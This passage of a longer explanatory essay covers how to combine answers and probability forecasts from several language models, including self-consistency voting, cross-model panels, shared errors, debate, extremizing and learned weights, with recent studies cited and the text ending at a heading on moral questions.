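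The labels for the test should come from people or from a direct check, such as running the code. If a model supplies them, the table won't show the errors that model shares with the panel. When Kim and colleagues let one model grade others, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### Resampling one model or asking several

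The simplest panel is one model that answers the same question several times, with the most common answer taken as the result. This method is called self-consistency. The model samples its words partly at random, so its reasoning differs from run to run. Voting removes mistakes that vary between runs, but not a mistake that the model makes on most runs.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives an example of each case. A vote among five answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, raised accuracy on arithmetic from 81% to 99%. On medical questions, the same vote raised it only from 78.7% to 79.4%. Evidently, most of the arithmetic errors were random, while most of the medical errors recurred across the answers.

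*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested whether models can correct another model's recurring mistakes. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and two methods chose among them. Self-consistency picked the most common answer. The cross-model method picked the answer with the most support from DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each of which had solved the problem without seeing Qwen's solutions.

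On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, the cross-model method answered 17 problems correctly (56.7%) and self-consistency answered 11 (36.7%). At least one of the twelve solutions was correct for 17 problems, so the other models picked a correct solution whenever there was one.

A test of thirty problems is small, and the gains were smaller on larger tests. The cross-model method gained 7.2 percentage points on 674 olympiad problems and 1.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier mathematics problems. On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it gained 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

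The other models might also have been better than Qwen at these problems. In a fairer test, Liu compared panels of different models with panels of repeated answers from each model in turn, so that the average member was equally accurate in both. On AIME 2024, the mixed panels were still 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate, depending on panel size. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, their advantage ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

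The error correlations are consistent with the AIME 2024 result. Errors in repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.41 for errors from models of different families. By the usual formula, 32 repeated answers are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, and answers from four different models are equivalent to 1.8. The majority answer was right on 43.3% of the problems with 32 answers from Qwen and on 70.0% with the four models.

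Self-consistency produced fewer correct answers on these problems, but the degree of agreement among its repeated answers was a better guide to which of the chosen answers were right. A system could therefore use different models to choose the answer and repeated runs to help estimate how reliable that answer is, though Liu did not test that combination.

### When every model is wrong

If every model gives the same wrong answer, comparing their answers can't reveal the error. Liu derives a formula for how often this happens. Let M be the number of models and p the probability that each is right on a particular question. Let s be the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer. On that question, all M models are wrong with probability (1−p)ᴹ, and if they are, they all give the popular wrong answer with probability sᴹ. Because p differs between questions, the first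 factor has to be averaged over them:

**share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer = sᴹ × average of (1−p)ᴹ**

The average depends on the models' mean accuracy and error correlation. For four models that are right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5, Liu's version of the formula gives an average of 0.123, compared with 0.3⁴, or 0.008, if their errors were independent. The models agree on a wrong answer on 0.1% of questions if s is 0.3 and on about 5% if s is 0.8. Accuracy and error correlation are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the wrong answers coincide.

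Competition mathematics usually has a low s. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so models that make different mistakes seldom arrive at the same number. Liu's four models never agreed on a wrong answer in 60 AIME problems, and they agreed on one in only 0.4% of MATH-500 problems. They agreed on a wrong answer for 6 of 198 GPQA questions (3.0%) and for 14.3% of the questions on a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question.

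Two of the six GPQA cases were grading mistakes. In the other four, the models all applied the same convention or assumption. In one case, every model reported a chemical energy per mole, while the official answer gave the same quantity per gram. The models make the same errors of this kind because they have learned the same habits, so asking another model with those habits would not expose the errors.

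However, mathematics is not always safer: the shared-error rate was 4.0% on the olympiad problems, higher than on GPQA. But the four models agreed unanimously on 53% of the olympiad problems and only 13% of the GPQA questions, so a unanimous answer was wrong about 7.5% of the time on the olympiad problems and 23% of the time on GPQA. A builder should also record this error rate among unanimous answers, because the shared-error rate across all questions can be low simply because the models rarely agree, even if their agreement is unreliable.

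Models can also all be wrong in different ways. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that the rate of joint failure, whatever the wrong answers are, limits every scheme that returns one of the members' answers. Such schemes include majority votes and routers, which choose a model for each question. If all the models are wrong on a share β of questions, then

**accuracy of any vote or router ≤ 1 − β**

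A scheme that chooses among its members' answers cannot return a right answer when every member is wrong. Its accuracy is therefore at most 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every member gets wrong. Subtracting the best model's accuracy from 1 − β gives the most that combining could add. This limit does not apply to a scheme that writes a new answer or brings in new evidence.

Chen measured β, the share of problems that every model gets wrong, for 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. The best model solved 83.6%, so a router that always picked a correct model when there was one could have added 11.2 percentage points. The estimate of β is rough, because 17 failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 8%.

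On each of 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of those questions and had the models write their own answers, every model failed on 10 of them. The format evidently matters more than the subject here. With four options and dozens of models, some model will usually pick the right letter by luck. This raises the limit but provides no way to recognise the lucky guess. Liu's GPQA examples also use written-out answers, which may be why shared errors appeared there.

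In practice, a panel can score far below the limit. On the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3% and the best model on 90.5%. On a mixture of easier tests, Chen trained a router that scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best model. Three more sophisticated routers gained nothing.

Chen proves that the mean error correlation does not determine β when there are three or more models. The table illustrates why with two panels in which models 1, 2 and 3 answer four yes-or-no questions. It lists which models are wrong in each panel.

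| Question | Wrong in panel A | Wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| First | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Second | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Third | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Fourth | 2 and 3 | 1 |

In both panels, each model is wrong on half the questions and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of them, so every correlation is zero. Panel B's models are all wrong on one question, which never happens in Panel A, but Panel B's majority is right on the other three questions, while Panel A's is right on only one. A builder couldn't tell which panel to use from the correlation alone or from β alone.

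The builder should therefore count complete failures and majority errors directly from the table of answers rather than estimating them from pairwise correlations. For example, a standard statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted complete failure on 2.1% of the MATH-500 problems, less than half the rate that Chen observed.

### Why a panel can beat resampling but not its best member

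Kohli's results make panels look nearly useless, and Liu's make them look very effective. Much of this difference comes from what they compared panels with. Kohli compared a panel with its best member, while Liu mainly compared it with repeated answers from one model, which need not be the best. Liu accepts that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in strength. On a coding test, the panel scored 90.9% and its best member 93.3%.

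In Chen's study of all 455 three-model panels that 15 models can form, the majority answer was on average 10 points less accurate than the panel's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. But when the models were similarly accurate, a panel of three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on one test. The gain was smaller on MATH-500 and could have been due to chance.

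The number of possible wrong answers also matters. The models from different families in Liu's study had a mean error correlation of 0.47, higher than the 0.391 in Kohli's, yet voting helped them more on mathematics. The correlation measures whether two models are wrong together, not whether they give the same wrong answer. If two of four models are right and the other two make different mistakes, the right answer wins because each wrong answer gets only one vote. On a yes-or-no question, the two wrong models must give the same answer, so the vote is tied.

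Adding more voters doesn't help on questions that each model is more likely to get wrong than right. *Odds Law* shows that, in a common statistical model of correlated errors, any positive correlation implies that some such questions exist. The number of these questions depends on the task.

If one model is clearly the best on the test, the builder should normally return that model's answer and use the others to flag doubtful cases. If several models are about equally good, or nobody has the labels to rank them, a vote across different models is a better default than resampling one of them. The vote need not use every model on every question. Liu asked two models first and asked two more only when the first two disagreed. This matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 answers per question on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA.

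### Should the members see each other's answers?

Experiments with people give reasons both for and against letting members of a group see one another's answers. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate quantities such as crime figures over several rounds. When the students could see one another's estimates, the estimates converged and the students became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the danger that, in a crowd that starts with a bias, estimates will cluster more tightly around the biased value after people learn what others think.

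In 2017, however, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that exchanging estimates made a group's average more accurate when everyone had equal influence. People whose first estimates were good tended to revise them less, so the others moved towards them. When one person's estimate reached everybody, the group moved towards that estimate, whether it was right or wrong. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the outcome depends on how the first estimates are distributed as well as on the pattern of contacts.

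AI debate follows a similar procedure. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again, often for a few rounds before a final vote. But if the models are copies of one another, none is better informed than the rest, so the exchange may not help for the reason it did in the 2017 experiment.

Choi and colleagues turned this into a mathematical argument. In their model, each copy treats the answers it reads as evidence and shifts towards them in proportion to their number. If each copy has a 60% chance of being right on some question, then on average 60% of the answers it reads are right, so its expected chance of being right after reading them is still 60%. This makes the chance a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. If the copies debate until they all agree, their shared answer is right 60% of the time. A vote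 among five copies before the debate is right 68% of the time if their errors are independent.

This result assumes that correct answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested what would happen if they were, by having copies that had found the right answer keep it regardless of what the other copies answered. Debate then beat voting by a wide margin. A real system can't use that rule, because it would need to know the right answer already.

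In experiments with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the best form of debate averaged 73.8% across seven tests, and a simple vote averaged 76.9%. The whole difference came from arithmetic, where debate did badly. On the other six tests, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting led by 72.4% to 69.9%. Debate did better in one variation, where the copies answered medical questions while playing roles such as doctor and psychologist. There it scored 84.2%, and voting scored 82.4%.

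Later experiments measured how debate affects independence. For each of three small models, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three copies that debated with copies that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Debate was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. But compared with copies that reflected alone, debating copies were unanimously wrong on an additional 3.1% to 7.4% of questions.

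On questions where the copies had first disagreed, three debaters were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes after twelve rounds, while three copies reflecting alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. When a debate turned a two-to-one split into unanimity, the copies settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. This tendency to follow the majority explains why debate is often about as accurate as a vote.

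The reasons a model gives for changing its answer are not good evidence that it was persuaded. Batra and colleagues made models answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B went on to change its answer, this immediate answer already matched the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. So in many cases the model had reached its new answer before writing any argument for it.

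These are small models, and copies of one model are an unfavourable case for debate. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from seven providers to judge whether pieces of code were correct. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. When models changed their verdicts, 96% of the changes were towards the majority they had been shown. These figures cover 291 of the 600 pieces of code. The rest were excluded because some model's reply was unreadable in at least one round, and they were mostly harder cases.

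Much of this convergence didn't require contact between the models. When Shu asked them to look again without showing them anything from the others, unanimity rose 80% as much as it did in the debate. Showing them the others' verdicts without reasons produced 92% of the debate's rise, and showing them random verdicts with standard justifications produced 69%. A builder who measures agreement after any second pass may therefore overestimate how much the first answers supported one another.

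The disagreement that the debate removed was useful. Before the debate, at least one model had dissented on two-thirds of the panel's errors, and after three rounds every remaining error was unanimous. Shu also replaced one model's vote with the result of running the code on a fifth of its test cases. Before the debate, this changed 8 of 2,037 decisions, all for the better, but after one round it changed none. By then, a single vote could have overturned only two verdicts, and after the second round it could not have overturned any.

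The system should therefore store every model's first answer before the models confer, and use those answers for the vote and the error table. It should also run any outside check before they confer. If a debate follows, the builder can compare its result with the first vote on the labelled questions. Debate is most likely to help when the models have read different documents or used different tools.

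## Combining probability forecasts

A vote shows which side each panel member takes, but not how sure that member is. A forecast such as "70% likely" gives both. A system that receives several forecasts has to combine them into one number, and the best method depends on how accurate the forecasters are and how much of their evidence overlaps, which the system cannot determine from the forecasts alone.

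### Galton's ox and the spread identity

In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton described a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The 787 legible entries had a median of 1,207 pounds and a mean of 1,197, and the dressed ox weighed 1,198 pounds. The middle half of the guesses ran from 1,162 to 1,236 pounds, so most visitors' guesses were much less accurate than the median or the mean.

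An exact identity accounts for part of this success. Call the mean squared distance of the estimates from their own average the spread. Then

**squared error of the average = members' average squared error − spread**

Each member's error is the average's error plus the member's difference from the average. Squaring this sum and taking the mean over the members gives the identity, because the differences sum to zero and so the cross term vanishes. The identity holds on every question, whereas the error formula for averages described expected errors over many questions.

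It applies to probabilities too, if the outcome counts as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose three forecasters put the chance that the street's takings will fall at 50%, 70% and 90%, and takings do fall. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.027 equals the spread of the forecasts. The mean of a forecaster's squared errors over many questions is the Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

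Since the spread is never negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of its members. It can easily be larger than the best member's squared error, as it is here.

The identity does not prove that a more diverse crowd is more accurate, because nobody can change the spread while holding the members' errors fixed. If a fourth forecaster joins with a forecast of 10%, the spread more than triples to 0.088, but the members' average squared error rises to 0.29, and the error of the average more than doubles to 0.203. Similarly, profit equals revenue minus costs, but that doesn't show that a company can raise its profit by raising its revenue, because extra revenue usually brings extra costs. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, accepts this criticism of the identity and cites forecasting data in which a larger spread accompanied a larger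 collective error. Whether a new forecaster helps depends on how its errors relate to the others' errors across many questions, which can be learned only from a record of past forecasts.

### What three forecasts of 70% are worth

Suppose three forecasters each start out thinking there is a 50% chance that takings will fall. Each then studies some evidence and raises that estimate to 70%. If all three read the same survey of traders and drew the same conclusion from it, the second and third forecasts add no information, and the combined forecast should be 70%.

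Now suppose one forecaster read the survey, another analysed card payments in a nearby town, and the third counted shoppers during a trial closure. If these pieces of evidence are independent once the true answer is fixed, each multiplies the odds of a fall by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Together they multiply even odds by (7/3)³, or 12.7, which gives a probability of about 93%. The correct probability is higher than any of the forecasts because no forecaster has seen all the evidence. If the evidence partly overlaps, the probability lies between 70% and 93%. It would be 84% if the three forecasts were worth two independent ones.

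Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Write L(p) for the log-odds of a probability, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is 0 at 50% and positive above it. If s is the shared starting probability and the n forecasters weigh their own evidence correctly, then

**L(answer) = L(s) + w × sum of [L(pᵢ) − L(s)]**

where the weight w is 1 for independent evidence and 1/n for identical evidence.

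The starting probability matters as much as the overlap in evidence. Suppose about 10% of the town's bakeries close in any year, and three forecasters with independent evidence each raise their estimate for one bakery from 10% to 20%. Each has multiplied the odds of closure by 2.25, and multiplying the original odds by 2.25 three times gives a combined probability of 56%. If the starting probability were assumed to be 50%, each 20% forecast would count as evidence against closure, and the combined probability would be 1.5%.

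The same three numbers can therefore justify very different answers. An aggregator should ask each forecaster for its probability, its starting rate and the evidence it used. If the aggregator can read the evidence itself, it may do better to make one forecast from all the evidence.

### Averages and extremizing

Most systems receive only the probabilities and combine them with a fixed rule. The simplest rules are the mean and the median. The log-odds mean averages the log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. Extremizing pushes the combined probability away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1 (1.5 in the table).

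| Three forecasts | Mean | Median | Log-odds mean | Log-odds mean, extremized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 78% |
| 60%, 70%, 95% | 75% | 70% | 80% | 89% |
| 60%, 70%, 99.9% | 77% | 70% | 94% | 98% |

In the last row, one forecaster moves from 95% to 99.9%. The median stays the same, the mean rises by less than 2 percentage points, and the log-odds mean rises by 14. The larger rise is appropriate if the forecaster has seen the signed contract for the closure, but it is a serious fault if the forecaster is a model that often gives 99.9% and is often wrong. A single forecast of exactly 100% forces the log-odds mean to 100% unless another forecaster has given 0%. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, trims the extreme forecasts before taking the geometric mean of the odds, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario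 Analysis* (2026).

Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing in 2014. The first is that forecasts near the ends of the probability scale have more room to err towards the middle than away from it. Suppose the evidence justifies 95%, and two forecasters misjudge it by equal amounts in log-odds, one saying 98.8% and the other 80.9%. Their mean is 90%, while their log-odds mean is 95%. This distorts the mean but not the median. The second reason is that each forecaster holds back because it knows only part of the evidence, as in the 70% example. This affects the mean, the median and the log-odds mean alike.

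In the same year, Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed a model in which a single multiplier, estimated from past questions, controls how far to extremize. In later work, they related the right amount of extremizing to how much the forecasters' information differs. So there is little reason to extremize the combined forecast of three models that read the same search results. If the forecasters are overconfident, the best multiplier can be below 1, which pulls the combined forecast towards 50%.

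### The surprisingly popular answer

Averaging and extremizing both fail when most of the crowd favors the wrong answer. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can recover the right answer from an informed minority without any record of past accuracy. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

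Suppose 70% of residents trust the leaflet with the misprinted traffic count and say that the street carries more than 8,000 cars, while 30% have seen the original count and say that it doesn't. Those who trust the leaflet expect 90% of people to agree with them. Those who know about the misprint realise that it has misled most people, so they expect 80% to answer "more than 8,000". The average prediction for that answer is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%, but only 70% gave it. The other answer, which is correct, got 30% against a predicted 13%, so the rule selects it.

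In tests on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. It works because people who know the truth often also know the popular mistake, while people who make the mistake don't know there is an alternative.

The "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that more people give than was predicted, can also pick a false answer. Suppose 10% of residents believe a false rumour that the bus company will leave town, and they expect 40% of people to share their belief. The other 90% have barely heard the rumour and expect 3% to believe it. The average prediction is 6.7%, which is below the actual 10%, so the rule picks the rumour. A panel of AI models could use the rule only if some member had information the others lacked and the models could predict one another's answers.

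### Weights learned from past forecasts

In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues published the best-known early test of a crowd of language models. They took the median forecast of 12 models on each of 31 yes-or-no questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the models and a crowd of 925 people. With only 31 questions, the test could have missed a sizeable difference, and the researchers did not compare the median with other ways of combining the forecasts.

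Douven compared several rules on a harder test. He asked 15 models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, about events on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models had no web search. The outcomes of 94 questions became known only after every model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised them.

On those questions, the mean of the 15 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343. Always forecasting 50% would have beaten both. For the ten larger models alone, the mean scored 0.312 and the log-odds mean scored 0.360. The log-odds mean could be worse because some models were confident and wrong, since it gives confident forecasts more influence.

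Douven then fitted a logistic regression to 160 older questions. It multiplies each model's forecast by a learned weight, which can be negative, adds the results, and converts the sum to a probability. It scored 0.241 on the 94 new questions, better than any single model. A small neural network scored 0.264, so the more flexible formula had no clear benefit.

Douven credits the improvement to differences between the models' errors. The regression tended to give larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors correlated less with those of the other models. It gave no more weight to accurate models than to inaccurate ones. But the rank correlation between weight size and independence, 0.48 across 15 models, was just short of conventional statistical significance.

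Much of the regression's gain came from keeping forecasts closer to 50%. Replacing the mean with a constant 50% would have improved the score by 0.063, compared with 0.072 for the regression. The regression beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, as one would expect if it mainly reduced the penalty for wrong forecasts. Douven also extracted a formula from the neural network that uses only two models and always gives an answer between 27% and 73%. It scored 0.243, but Douven had derived it from data that included about half of the same questions. Still, the regression could partly distinguish true statements from false ones. Given one of each, it rated the true one higher about 63% of the time, while the mean did no better than chance.

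Fitting weights to old questions is also risky because a model may remember the outcomes, and the weights would then reward its memory rather than its forecasting skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions settled before its training data ended and on 44% of those settled later. The larger models' mean forecast beat that of the small models by a wide margin on the full set of questions, but most of this advantage disappeared on the 94 new ones.

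Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used far more data in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. The forecasts came from ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which models forecast events whose outcomes are not yet known. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. In each group, they tested whether two weaker models could together match the strongest one.

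When the researchers combined two forecasts using learned weights, 28% of the 1,121 weaker pairs matched or beat the strongest model, compared with 6% when they averaged the forecasts. The weighted sum was at least as accurate as both of its members for 96% of pairs, compared with 66% for the average. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model brought little further improvement.

At least one weaker pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups, but this figure overstates how well pooling works. The researchers identified the successful pairs from their test scores, whereas a builder has to choose a pair in advance. They also split the data at random, so related parts of one question could appear in both the training and test halves.

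Learned weights on the log-odds did much worse, succeeding for only 7% of pairs. One possible reason is that the models lean towards "yes". Weights on the probabilities that add up to less than 1 lower every forecast, which corrects this lean. The log-odds version had no constant term, so it always left two forecasts of 50% at 50%. Correcting the lean can't fully explain the pairs' success, since Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating single models did not generally account for it.

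Learning weights also introduces estimation errors. Economists have long known that, because of these errors, simple averages often beat weights that should in theory be better. Very roughly, fitting k weights to N past questions increases the remaining squared error on new forecasts by a fraction k/N. With 14 free weights, that is about 9% for 160 questions and 28% for 50.

A builder with only a few dozen settled questions can instead estimate two numbers: a constant to correct a general lean toward "yes" or "no", and a multiplier for the log-odds mean to correct overconfidence or underconfidence. The builder should then test any learned rule on new questions against the plain mean, the best single model, a fixed forecast of 50%, and the historical rate of "yes" answers. If the rule can't beat the last two, the models are adding no useful information.

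### Choosing which forecasters to combine

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) studied which models to combine when a system is limited to five forecasts per question. They used five models with access to research gathered in advance: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model they had trained for forecasting. Each team of five forecasts could include at most three from any one model, which left 101 possible teams. They scored every team on 113 questions, on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

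The best team used the specially trained model twice and Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok once each. To measure each model's contribution, the researchers excluded it and found the best team from the rest. Performance fell by 1.7 points without Grok, 0.6 without the trained model, and less than 0.1 without GPT-5 or Gemini. Grok ranked third on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini made such similar forecasts that either could largely replace the other.

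This is better evidence for diversity than the spread identity, because removing a model measures its effect on accuracy directly. But the differences are small, and the researchers, who work for a forecasting company, calculated no margins of error. They also used the same questions to pick the best team and to score it. The method is the useful lesson, and a builder can repeat it on other models by removing each member in turn and measuring the loss of accuracy on fresh questions.

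Pooling helped much less in a forecasting tournament that Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) describe in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. Language models, 346 managers and three investors judged which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money, while fundraising was still under way. The researchers combined rankings rather than probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best investor's ranking and 0.19 for the managers' combined ranking.

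Adding the best investor to Gemini lowered the correlation to 0.67. Adding the second-best model, GPT-5 Mini, instead raised it to 0.77, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Every larger combination, including the top three models together and all 20 together, did worse than Gemini alone.

However, Gemini's lead became clear only after the projects had closed. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, the models' accuracy rankings in the two tests correlated at only 0.54. A builder who must choose in advance may well pick a model that ends up third or fifth, and using a small pool of strong models protects against that.

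Results from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, suggest that pooling a few of the best bots works better than pooling many. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared teams of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, on a scale where 0 means equal accuracy and negative scores mean the bots did worse. The top bot alone scored −4.51. The median forecast of the best two to ten bots scored about −2, with no clear difference between those sizes. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse because weaker bots dominated the median.

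### How much of a forecasting error is shared judgement

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Each forecast's error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs, and Spiro concluded that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

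The correlation between models' forecast errors overstates how much their judgements have in common, because each error also depends on the outcome, which the models can't control. Suppose two people who have never met each give heads a 50% chance on each of a hundred fair coin tosses. Nobody could forecast better, but both have an error of −0.5 on every head and +0.5 on every tail, so the correlation between their errors is 1.

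More generally, let q be the best probability that anyone could give for an event. A forecaster's error is then the sum of two parts: q minus the outcome, which is the same for everyone, and the forecaster's own misjudgement of q. The shared part has a variance of q(1−q). Let U be the average of q(1−q) across questions and J the variance of each forecaster's misjudgements. If the misjudgements are independent of one another and of the outcomes, then

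**error correlation = U / (U + J)**

If every event has a 30% chance, U is 0.21. Forecasters who typically misjudge that chance by 15 percentage points have a J of 0.0225, so the correlation between their errors is 0.90. By this measure they look less independent than Spiro's three models, even though their reasoning has nothing in common.

Spiro's figures let us roughly separate the two parts. The Metaculus community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. If that forecast was close to the best possible, U is about 0.084. With their general lean removed, the models' errors had an average variance of about 0.163. If the models' misjudgements were independent, their errors would therefore have a correlation of 0.084/0.163, or about 0.5. The observed correlation of 0.77 implies that the misjudgements were also correlated, at about 0.5.

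That overlap is still substantial, and similar to what other researchers have measured between models on benchmarks with known answers. Three such models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, rather than the 1.2 that a correlation of 0.77 would suggest. Some of the overlap may come from information the models all lacked rather than from similar reasoning, because the Metaculus forecasters could follow the news and the models could not.

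Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported between human forecasters. That comparison would be fair only if people had forecast the same kind of yes-or-no events and the researchers had calculated the errors in the same way. To measure shared judgement more directly, a builder can subtract a good reference forecast, such as the market price at the time, from each model's forecast and correlate the differences.

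Regardless of this argument, all three models in Spiro's data overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The average of their forecasts would still be about 11 points too high, but recalibration on past questions could remove most of that bias.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

The best AI forecasters now roughly match the best human ones on standard questions about whether an event will happen by a given date. They search for current news, which Douven's models could not do, and many combine several forecasts. The company Cassi's system, for example, gathers forecasts from several models and has another model analyze their reasoning before it gives a final probability.

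That description comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, found that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

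The human forecasts date from 2024, however, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with "a frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the institute itself acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

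Another critic points out that the systems receive the current market price with each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. A good score on these questions may therefore show mainly that a forecaster knows when not to change the market price. Several of a panel's forecasts may also be adjusted copies of the same price, in which case extremizing them would count it several times.

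Metaculus avoids both problems by asking people and bots the same new questions in the same period and hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The team of the ten best bots scored −20.0 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the score has since risen to −0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. The team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so which bots are on the team now matters far more than the difference between the best bots and the best people. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

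*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, bots were in first, fourth and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but the standings are public.

Results are less trustworthy when the questions were settled before the models answered. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis from Metaculus, warns that several claims of AI beating superforecasters are based on such tests, in which information about the outcome can leak into the model's training data or search results.

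Success on standard questions doesn't guarantee success on the questions a council would ask. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else does, among the remaining challenges. For example, a council might ask, "How likely are takings to fall if we close the street?" and compare the answer with the forecast for leaving the street open. It will carry out only one of the two plans, so nobody can score the other forecast. A forecaster may also mistake changes that were already under way for effects of the closure, since councils tend to close streets where trade is already changing. Weights and corrections learned from standard questions may not work for conditional ones. A better test would compare streets that other towns have closed with similar streets that stayed open.

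## Combining views on contested values

A year after the main street closes to traffic, anyone can check a forecast of sales against the shops' accounts, but no later event will show whether a quieter street is worth longer journeys for people who cannot walk far. If two rules for combining views give opposite answers to that question, the system's builder has to justify the choice of rule without relying on outcomes.

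### Could a jury theorem apply to moral questions?

Many philosophers hold that moral questions have true answers. People give reasons for their moral views and sometimes admit they were mistaken, which would be odd if those views were only tastes. If there is a right answer about the street, and each of 401 residents independently has a 60% chance of finding it, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. In 1988, Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld used this kind of reasoning to interpret Rousseau. In their reading, citizens vote on what the common good requires rather than on what suits them, and the majority's verdict is evidence of what it requires.

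On moral questions, nobody can check whether the voters are competent or independent. Suppose that on each of a hundred such questions, about 80% of residents give one answer and 20% the other. This would happen if each resident independently found the truth 80% of the time, but also if a shared upbringing drew 80% of them to one answer, whether or not it was true. The votes look the same in both cases, so no statistic calculated from them can tell the cases apart. An answer key would, but we can get one for traffic counts and not for moral questions.

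Testing people's competence on moral questions that now seem settled, such as slavery or votes for women, would do little to support the argument. Majorities of those entitled to vote often got these questions wrong for generations, and people's competence on questions they no longer dispute is weak evidence of their competence on the ones they still do. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls separately objected that simple probability calculations don't apply to voters, because voters influence one another through discussion.

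Agreement among AI models on a moral question is weaker evidence still, because their errors correlate substantially even on questions where researchers can measure them. There may well be a true answer about the street, but counting votes isn't a reliable way to find it. Arguments can improve people's views, for example by exposing a factual mistake or an inconsistency.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

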